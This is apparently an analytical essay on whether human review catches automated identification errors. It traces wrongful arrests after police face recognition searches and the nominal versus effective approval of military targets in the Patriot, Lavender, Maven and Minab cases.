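Under police guidance, a face search result is an investigative lead, meaning a reason to look into someone, because the search may have found the wrong person. Evidence of identity, by contrast, makes it likely that the person committed the crime. The two differ partly in degree. In the earlier example of a gallery of a million people, 31% of matches were right. A detective with no other suspects would be foolish to ignore a 31% chance, but arresting everyone who matched would mean arresting about two innocent people for every culprit.

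A lead also gives police a place to look for evidence. A resemblance between the candidate and the culprit adds little to the lead, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance.

The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a face recognition search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", and Detroit's 2019 policy warned in capital letters against treating one as a positive identification. ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* quotes both and describes how officers elsewhere disregarded similar warnings. In Louisiana, police obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid based solely on a result from Clearview AI, a company that searches photographs collected from the internet, although their agency's contract with Clearview required further research to verify any identity. Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been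 to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail. In Indiana, a detective applied for a warrant after using Clearview "to positively identify the female suspect".

Most of these policies also called for further investigation without defining it, so a detective could compare the two photographs, or show them to a witness, and believe he had complied.

### Kimberlee Williams

The case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Lawton, Oklahoma, is unusually well documented because the bank's memos and the police paperwork survive. The ACLU (2026), which represents her, quotes them in letters to three Maryland police departments. The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, adds court records and a video of her police interview.

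In late December 2019, a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 in two visits to a SunTrust bank in Potomac, Maryland. The bank's fraud investigator sent stills of her from the security footage through CrimeDex, a network where police and corporate investigators ask each other for tips. Somebody replied that face recognition software had listed Kimberlee Williams as a possible match.

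That person's identity is still unclear. CrimeDex's founder told the Post that the service does not search faces itself, but that any user could have run the pictures through other software. The surviving papers do not identify the software, the gallery, the picture used or the other candidates.

On 3 March 2020 the bank's investigator told the Montgomery County police that a reply to his alert had "suggested, using facial recognition software, Kimberlee Williams as the suspect". In his next sentence he said that a comparison of arrest photographs with the bank's stills had "resulted in the identification of Williams". He did not say who had made the comparison.

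Ten days later he wrote to the police in Prince George's and Anne Arundel counties, where a woman had made similar withdrawals in January. This time he did not mention the software. He wrote that the impostor "was recognized as Kimberlee Williams, a suspect in previous Truist Bank case". (SunTrust had become part of Truist.) That case was the one in Montgomery County, where Williams was a suspect only because of the face search. A detective who read this memo could easily have thought that someone at the bank already knew Williams as a fraudster and had recognised her.

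On 20 April a Montgomery detective wrote in an email that he was "unsure how" the bank had identified Williams and that he would need "a separate verification". He copied the email to officers in the other two counties. The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried out that verification, and a different Montgomery detective signed the application for charges.

| Document | Account of how Williams became the suspect |
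|---|---|
| Bank's memo to Montgomery County, 3 March 2020 | Somebody "suggested" her, "using facial recognition software" |
| Bank's memo to the other two counties, 13 March | The impostor "was recognized as" Williams |
| Anne Arundel police report, 1 April | The bank's sentence, copied word for word |
| Montgomery application for charges | "The bank investigator developed Williams as the suspect" |
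| Prince George's application for charges | She "was recognized from earlier ID Thefts the bank suffered" |

The uncertainty disappeared in stages. The person who ran the search presumably saw a list of candidates, perhaps with scores. The bank's investigator passed on one name and said that software had suggested it. The Montgomery detective knew about the software from the bank's first memo but did not mention it in his application. The bank did not tell the detectives in the other two counties about the software, so they could not have disclosed it, though they could have asked how the bank recognised her.

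The three investigations also seemed to support one another. In its letter to the Prince George's police, the ACLU points out that their detective's phrase about "earlier ID Thefts" misdescribed the bank's information. The phrase made a single unverified search sound like a history of offences against the bank.

Each of the three departments took one further step and compared photographs, making four comparisons in all, including the one at the bank. The Montgomery detective wrote that he had "confirmed" Williams was the woman in the pictures, and the Prince George's detective wrote that her prison photographs "matched" them. According to the ACLU's letter to the Anne Arundel department, its detective compared the pictures side by side and recorded a belief that Williams was responsible.

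The four people who agreed on the match were all comparing the same two women, so whatever made the faces look alike to one person would probably do the same to the next. In the earlier example, one detective's agreement raised the chance that a match was right from 31% to 56%. Agreement among four such people would raise it to about 97% if their errors were independent, but the chance would stay at 56% if the last three comparisons added nothing.

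Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, told the Post that the photographs showed "very clearly different people", with differences in the nose, the eyes and the moles. Wells already knew that prosecutors had dropped the case, which makes differences easier to see, but a detective could have checked the moles.

The police also had information that should have made them doubt the match. Williams's criminal record showed a job in Oklahoma and earlier addresses in Ohio and Colorado, but no contact with Maryland. Her public Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma at the relevant time. One of the fraudulent cheques was made out to a name unconnected to the victims' accounts, and there is no record that anyone looked into it. Detectives in Montgomery and Anne Arundel did mention her past arrests for writing bad cheques. As in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, a record of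 similar crimes probably made her look more like the culprit.

None of the three departments had a policy on face recognition at the time, although the chiefs' association had published its guidance the year before. One department told the Post that it "independently investigates and corroborates any outside tips and leads" before it applies for charges, and that a court official reviews every application. The official in these cases could review only what the detectives had written.

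The warrants went unserved for months. On 23 June 2021 Williams went with her daughter to deliver a food order to an army base near Lawton, and a routine identity check at the gate turned up the warrants. She spent about three weeks in an Oklahoma jail before an officer flew her to Maryland. In the interview room she said she had never been to Maryland before, offered to take a polygraph and named relatives who could give her an alibi. An officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you."

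Montgomery prosecutors dropped their case on 14 October, and Williams was transferred to a jail in Prince George's County to wait for the other two cases. Prosecutors dropped those on 13 and 17 December. She had spent 177 days in custody and lost her job. She learned only years later that a face search had led to her arrest.

### What went unchecked in other cases

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) looked for the same pattern in police records. The newspaper identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to judge. Fifteen of the remaining 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", the same term the FBI had used for Brandon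 Mayfield's fingerprint.

The Post also examined eight wrongful arrests. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that police failed to check an alibi in six of them, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*, which covers the same investigation, adds that police relied on problematic witness statements in six. The categories overlap, and the cases averaged nearly three of these failures each.

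Yu and Wessler's April 2026 list of fourteen arrests includes later cases with similar failures. At least seven followed a lineup or other witness identification that the face search had tainted. In the others, including Kimberlee Williams's, an officer's own comparison was often the only confirmation.

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 although a suspect had left DNA and fingerprints at the scene. The Post reports that this evidence clearly pointed to another man, while Yu and Wessler write that the police did not wait for the results. Either way, the police could have checked the match against evidence that did not depend on anyone's face, but they arrested Parks without doing so. An officer who had seen the suspect thought Parks's photograph matched his memory. Woodbridge later paid Parks $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

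Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition search led to her and a witness picked her photograph from a lineup. City policy had required further investigation of every search result for more than three years, and in her case that investigation was the lineup. Robert Williams had already sued over his own arrest. Detroit's police chief later acknowledged that a search result could taint a lineup built on it. Prosecutors dropped the case after a month.

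Christopher Gatlin's arrest shows how confidence in a search result can change what a witness says. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. After months without a suspect, a detective ran a still of one attacker, who wore a hood and a surgical mask, through facial recognition software. It returned several names, including Gatlin's, and the detective pursued him. The city had warned officers in its policy that such results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for a decision.

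The guard had a brain injury and told officers he remembered very little. At the lineup, according to the Post, he put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man. The officers did not immediately accept this choice, and when the guard became unsure, one of them encouraged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps. He then chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024 a judge watched the video of the lineup and excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The lead detective said, when asked in court, that this was not a reliable way to identify someone.

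Even someone who knows the suspect may confirm a false match under pressure. In 2022, Maryland transit police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm a search result identifying Sawyer. Unlike a detective comparing photographs of two strangers, the officer had met Sawyer, but he still confirmed the false match. He retracted the identification after Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront him.

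In New York in April 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler. A face template doesn't record height or weight, so only the police could check those, and doing so required no special skill at comparing faces.

The officers who interviewed Alvi Choudhury after his arrest in England saw that it was a mistake, but only after almost ten hours. Police might have caught the mistake sooner if they had looked at him in person before arresting him, and not just at his old police photograph.

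### Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, went to jail after one police department passed a search result to another. In spring 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were working on a similar case. Ratanpal (2026) reports that they ran fake identity cards through their own face recognition software, and that one search led to Lipps. West Fargo's police chief later said that the software, made by Clearview, had found a "potential suspect with similar features", and that his department had sent this to Fargo as "intelligence information", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

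A Fargo detective then compared pictures of Lipps with the suspect and wrote in court papers that her face, body type and hairstyle appeared to match, PPC Land reports. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. The department has since said it took further steps "independent of AI" before it sought charges. If the comparison was one of those steps, it was not independent, since the detective was looking at Lipps only because the software had found her.

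Lipps sued the city and the detective in September 2026. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that the detective did not disclose that the search had used the photograph on the fake card rather than the bank's footage. Even a correct match would have established only whose face was on the card, so police would still have had to show that the same woman had stood at the counter. The complaint also alleges that West Fargo considered the result too weak to support charges, and that the detective left out the warning that it was only a lead.

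News reports differ on how long Lipps was in jail. Many give six months, Ratanpal gives "more than five months", and some give 108 days. Officers arrested her on 14 July 2025, and she left jail 163 days (a little over five months) later, on 24 December. The 108 days cover only her time in Tennessee, before her transfer to North Dakota.

It is harder to say how much of that time was due to the face search. Fargo police say Lipps's Tennessee arrest was for a probation violation, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, but TechSpot reports that the jail booked her as a fugitive wanted in North Dakota. Both may be true. FindLaw notes that she contested her extradition, which lengthened her stay, and that prosecutors and a judge had approved the warrant. But her roughly 55 days in North Dakota resulted directly from the fraud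 charges. Prosecutors dropped them after her lawyer produced bank records of purchases she had made in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

Fargo's police chief at first defended the investigation. In March 2026 he admitted errors and said senior officers had not known about West Fargo's software and would not have allowed its use. He saw no sign of malice and suggested "maybe a lack of knowledge" (KFGO, 2026). The department has since barred its detectives from using other police departments' face recognition systems. That rule would have stopped the West Fargo result from starting the case, but a detective could still make the same comparison after a search by an approved state centre.

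In court, however, the city's lawyers deny all of Lipps's allegations and have asked the judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would bar her from refiling it, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Software or police work

Biometric Update, a trade publication, used the Post's findings to argue that the problem is police work, not the software. The strongest support for this is the case of Jason Vernau, one of the Post's eight, because the software identified him correctly. In 2024 Miami police ran a surveillance image from a bank through facial recognition, but the bank had sent them the wrong clip. It showed Vernau, an ordinary customer who had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the day that somebody else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. He spent three days in jail because nobody checked the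 time of the transaction or his bank accounts. Yu and Wessler leave him off their list, presumably because they count only false matches.

In the other cases, though, the software supplied a lookalike. An anonymous tip naming a random woman in Oklahoma would probably have been dismissed as soon as someone looked at her photograph. The software also could not handle the images well, and no search of the masked face in Gatlin's case could have been very reliable.

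In seven of the Post's eight cases, the person arrested was Black, which critics attribute to racial bias in the software. Differences in false match rates may well have contributed. Black people are also overrepresented in the arrest photographs that many police forces search, as Lazzaro notes, so they would appear more often among the false matches even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Police may also treat Black suspects differently once they have a name. Eight cases are far too few to show how much each factor contributed.

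The two sides are often describing the same arrest. In the formula for the human check, *e* × (1 − *c*), *e* is the share of the software's identifications that are wrong, and *c* is the share of those errors that police catch. Halving either *e* or the share that police miss would halve the mistaken arrests. Police departments have more control over *c*, because they can call an employer or ask how tall the suspect was, but they can't ensure that the culprit's photo is in the gallery.

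However, better police work might help less than the known cases suggest. The Post concluded that police could probably have cleared most of the eight before arrest through basic steps such as checking alibis. But people with strong alibis are also the most likely to get their charges dropped and to be among the known cases. Gatlin thought he had been at home with his family on the day of the attack, but the police did not approach him until eight months later, and he could not prove it. Others in his position may have pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and an alibi check would not have helped them.

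### How many searches go right

Police argue that face recognition finds culprits whom nobody could otherwise name. The detective in the St. Louis case had studied video, visited homeless shelters and questioned the victim before he tried the software. Police say the software has helped solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That investigation produced more than 1,200 convictions, according to the Post. In laboratory tests with clear photographs, the software performs almost perfectly.

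Both figures have limits. The 1,200 convictions came from the whole investigation, and the Post does not report how many began with a face search. Federal investigators also collected phone locations and social media posts, so the Capitol cases are better evidence for using a search as a lead than for arresting people on a match. NIST's results showed that the laboratory tests used much better images than detectives usually have.

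Some uncorroborated arrests are probably correct. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests after face searches, without independent evidence. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the Post reported them. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying officers must be able to use "common sense and available methods". The Post's figure of 15 out of 23 departments therefore includes every department that broke the rules at least once, whether or not it arrested the wrong person.

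To know how dangerous the practice is, one would need the error rate among arrests:

wrongful arrest rate = (known wrongful arrests + undiscovered ones) ÷ all arrests that followed a face search

Only the first number is available. The ACLU had counted fifteen known cases by June 2026. The table uses invented totals to show how much the result depends on the other two numbers.

| Arrests after a face search | If every wrongful arrest is known | If one in ten is known |
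|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.015% | 0.15% |

The highest rate is 200 times the lowest, and the list of fifteen gives no basis for choosing between them. The total is probably large. Clearview has told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its tools. But most searches may not lead to an arrest, and most departments do not have to report how often they search.

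The number of undiscovered errors is even harder to estimate. When the Post published its investigation, only seven states explicitly required police or prosecutors by law to disclose a face search. A defendant who pleads guilty, or whose charges prosecutors drop without explanation, may never learn that software was involved. Kimberlee Williams's case entered the public count almost five years after her arrest.

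Defenders of the technology could add that relying on witnesses is also dangerous. Mistaken witnesses contributed to 986 of the wrongful convictions that ended in exoneration in the United States since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. The same missing numbers prevent a fair comparison with the Post's eight face recognition cases, since police have used witnesses in vastly more cases. All eight ended in dismissal rather than conviction, but this doesn't show that courts catch the software's mistakes in time. Someone convicted after an undisclosed face search would probably be counted as the victim of a mistaken witness, if anyone discovered the error at all.

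The ACLU's conclusion that warnings are ineffective has a similar weakness, because it rests on a list of known wrongful arrests. Officers received a warning in most of those cases and made the arrest anyway, but the list leaves out cases where a warning led the detective to drop the candidate or find better evidence. The records of the 23 departments are better evidence on this point, because the Post did not select the departments for having arrested an innocent person. The records show that officers often relied on a match alone despite rules against it, but not how many arrests the rules prevented.

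## Nominal and effective approval of military targets

Because nobody can reverse an air strike, armed forces usually promise that a person will approve each one. In the Israeli military, only a commander can make the final decision to use force, according to the legal journal JUSTICE. The person who decides may still have no means of noticing a mistake, or no practical way to refuse.

### Four conditions for effective approval

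Approval is effective if the approver could have stopped a mistaken strike and probably would have. The approver needs time to examine the target, information beyond the software's output (such as the original video or an informant's report), and the authority to refuse. These three conditions come from the case for the human check. There must also be a real prospect that the approver will refuse a bad target. That prospect may be missing even when an officer has the formal power to refuse, because the officer knows that refusals bring a reprimand or works so fast that refusing never comes to mind.

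Nominal approval only records consent. It can help an investigator find out who authorised a strike, but the strike would have gone ahead whether or not the target was correctly identified. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that decision-support systems can leave people formally in charge while time pressure, limited attention and opaque software displace their judgement.

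The two kinds of approval differ in how much they raise the chance that a target is right:

odds after approval = odds before approval × (share of right targets approved ÷ share of wrong targets approved)

If 90% of proposed targets are correct, an officer who approves 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones raises the share of correct targets to about 97%. An officer who approves everything, or who refuses every tenth target at random, leaves the share at 90%, so a record of refusals does not prove that approval is effective. An army could test whether it is by planting known wrong targets in an exercise, much as researchers planted wrong suggestions among mammograms.

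### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them with software, and can fire with or without an operator's command. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in an organisation that used the automated settings by default.

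On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired and killed both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The battery also sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

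The crew had about one minute to decide. They had the authority to hold fire, and the Ministry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited. But they had little other information, because much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They were also unlikely to refuse, because the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar. Their approval was therefore closer to nominal than effective, although the decision was reasonable for people in their position.

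On 2 April another battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system misidentified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the order was only to ready the launchers, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. If so, nobody approved that target, even nominally.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had taught operators to trust the software. That approach would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired only nine missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a hypothetical rate, it would have reported about four false missiles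 along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

The Board wanted operators to have more control. It also judged that Patriot had probably destroyed all nine missiles, so a crew that questioned every alarm might have let one through.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were right, and then let officers adopt Lavender's list without going back to the raw intelligence. Before a strike, they said, an officer would mainly check that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women. One source spent about twenty seconds on each target and saw the job as an administrative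 "buffer", according to This Is Beirut's *Algorithms, Lavender and the Art of War*.

The list had about 37,000 people on it in the first weeks of the war, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. Checking that the target was a man provided evidence beyond the system's output, but it could expose only one sort of mistake. It would have caught a militant's old telephone that had passed to his sister, but not one that had passed to his brother.

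The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, as Sharma notes in the *Journal of Defence Studies*. The military also said the database was not a list of people its forces could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists and that it combines intelligence about individuals. The twenty-second reviews, the check that the target was a man, the 10% error rate and the figure of 37,000 all rest on the anonymous officers' accounts. Six people describing similar practices are better evidence than one, but their accounts cannot establish how every unit worked. The military's denial is also hard to test, because the military has not published records of how long analysts took or how many targets they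 refused.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. That would mean the officers were not showing automation bias, but it would not make their approval effective. If commanders had decided that 90% was good enough, an officer who doubted a particular name might have had no grounds for refusing it. The commanders' choice of threshold would have been the important decision, and it covered thousands of people at once. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low threshold could produce an effectively indiscriminate campaign.

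Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to accept. The NZ Herald reports that the human rights organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, put the number at about 15 for one low-level Hamas member. A former legal adviser to the military told the newspaper that in 2014 the number had been one for a high-level militant. Software also helped commanders with this decision by estimating from drone footage and telephone signals how many civilians were in an area. The military says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict.

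A more careful check would have been slow but possible. One officer spending twenty seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A hundred officers spending an hour on each name would need a little over nine 40-hour weeks. Not everyone on the list became a target, so the task would have been smaller than this.

### Experiments on approving targets

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets. They also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

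People with the least background switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The fall at the upper end is less certain than it looks. The 16% seems to be an extrapolation, since the published coefficients give that figure for a perfect score of 1 and nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the same curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people who know least. Switching also doesn't always indicate automation bias, because some of the advice was right. A more useful result is that when people who had done badly in the practice rounds switched between a right and a wrong answer, they ended up right about half the time if they had little background in AI and nearly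 70% of the time if they had a lot.

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested people with military experience on a decision much closer to Lavender's. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human officers.

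Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI, especially if many civilians were likely to die. Giving participants more of the underlying information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear that people will rubber-stamp AI recommendations so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

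This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's identification to a colleague's, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose participants approved 80% of the targets proposed by people and 70% of those proposed by the system. They would be averse to the algorithm, but if they approved 70% of its right targets and 70% of its wrong ones, their approval would still be nominal. The extra information might remove the gap by helping people recognise sound targets, or just by making every target more convincing.

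The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* describes experiments in which AI inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The participants seemed confident in what they could see for themselves, but an officer who approves a distant strike from a list of names has nothing comparable to look at.

### From a survey to an operations room

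The Israeli experiments are more realistic than most because they use a replica interface and military participants. Random assignment also lets the researchers isolate the effect of the source, which is impossible with reports from Gaza. But a survey participant can refuse a strike without consequences, because no commander is waiting for more targets and no colleague will ask why this one is taking so long. Participants in effect have the authority to refuse and a real prospect of refusing, both of which may be missing in a war.

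Repetition also matters, because an officer who has approved dozens of targets a day for weeks and seen hardly any errors has had time to stop checking. Horowitz and Kahn's participants judged only ten aircraft after the practice rounds, and the advice they received was right or wrong at random. Participants may also be more careful when they know researchers are studying them, as a reader of Schneier's blog pointed out.

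The experiments and the officers' accounts could therefore both be right. Soldiers might distrust an algorithm when they decide freely and still approve its targets in seconds when their unit requires it. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, and an experiment on individuals will not detect it. They suggest testing whole teams.

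### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and to combine intelligence for targeting. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, describes one of its early uses. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

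Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but to judge whether the people in it were a threat, the commander needed information that the detection could not provide.

Shabibi also compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Ratio |
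|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians instead of the 79 who died. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to just over 30 in 153, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

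Other changes could explain both increases. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, 2026) and may have been small at first. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus writes that special forces in Somalia initially found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, though more than half of its detections were wrong.

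The comparison therefore cannot establish that Maven caused civilian deaths, and The Intercept acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to isolate the role of AI from so few known cases. It does support Shabibi's narrower claim that there is no evidence for the view of Maven's advocates that it has reduced harm. To test either side's view, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software, what it proposed, and how often people rejected its proposals.

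Later users had a better product and many more targets. On one day during the war in Ukraine, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass 267 possible targets to Ukrainian forces, an average of one every five and a half minutes over 24 hours. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This sounds like nominal approval, but Kraus does not report how good those detections were or what checks followed, and the Ukrainians still had to decide whether to fire.

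### Operators who take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person with little control over an automated system may still be blamed when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In two of her examples, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they were using.

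Nominal approval seems made to give a later inquiry somebody to blame. If an officer has only a name and twenty seconds to review it, the signature contributes almost nothing to the decision.

Militaries already have rules that assign responsibility when a ship runs aground or an aircraft crashes, and Kahn expects them to have similar rules for AI. A captain is responsible for a ship without steering it, so responsibility does not require direct control. Freeing operators from responsibility could also make them less careful. In Skitka's experiment, the students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors.

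This answer works for a captain, who can train the crew, change the watch and order the ship to slow down. It works less well for a junior officer who cannot change the software, the threshold or the number of targets due by evening. Whoever set those terms should then bear most of the responsibility. Inquiries can take this approach, as the British review of the Tornado shootdown did when it found causes in the software, the crew's training, the missing communications equipment and the aircraft itself. Courts may find it harder, since criminal cases usually focus on individual guilt. Some lawyers propose strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, though Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, prefer another approach.

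### Oversight that makes a flawed tool acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require. Requiring human oversight can then do harm, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend.

The earlier formula for the human check shows how this could happen, once it includes the number of identifications, *N*:

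mistaken actions = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose an army strikes 100 proposed targets without checking them, and a tenth are wrong. It makes ten mistaken strikes. A human check that catches half the errors would reduce this to five. But if the promise of a check persuades the government to allow 300 proposed targets, the army will make 15 mistaken strikes, more than the ten it made without a check.

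Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, similarly argues that in Gaza, AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Shereshevsky worries about the number of targets even when every one is lawful. A human team might find a hundred targets in a year, while an AI system might generate fifty a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back simply because they lacked the capacity. An officer could carefully approve targets one at a time without ever having to consider whether the total was too high. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany suggest setting stricter limits on civilian harm for strikes that use these systems, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets.

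Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence came from civilian government, where an agency can often do without the algorithm. An army under missile attack may not have that choice, and for a given number of targets, a check that catches half the errors is much better than none. They can add that training may help, since the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of a similar age. It is also uncertain whether the check raises the number of strikes. Shereshevsky himself leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without AI.

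Green would keep the person, but he would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before adopting the system. The Patriot crew had only a minute, but an army could gather this evidence in peacetime by running exercises and counting how many wrong targets its officers refuse.

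## The Minab school strike: deference to software or to an old record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American military records still listed the building as part of the base. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir made for the Pentagon's Maven programme, to prepare strikes.

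Staff deferred to an AI identification if they approved the target because Maven recommended it, but if they approved it because an old database entry listed it as a military site, they could have made the same mistake using paper records.

### What officials have confirmed

President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", without giving evidence. The next day Bellingcat, which investigates using public images and video, said it had authenticated footage of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. An American official soon confirmed to The Washington Post that the military's initial investigation pointed to its own forces, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

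Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says the military had still not formally acknowledged responsibility in late September. The military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), but has not confirmed what those tools contributed to this strike. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from anonymous sources.

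Counts of the dead differ. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 boys and girls, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, for a total of 182. In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that at least 175 people had died, including about 120 children. The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, so someone may have confused the two.

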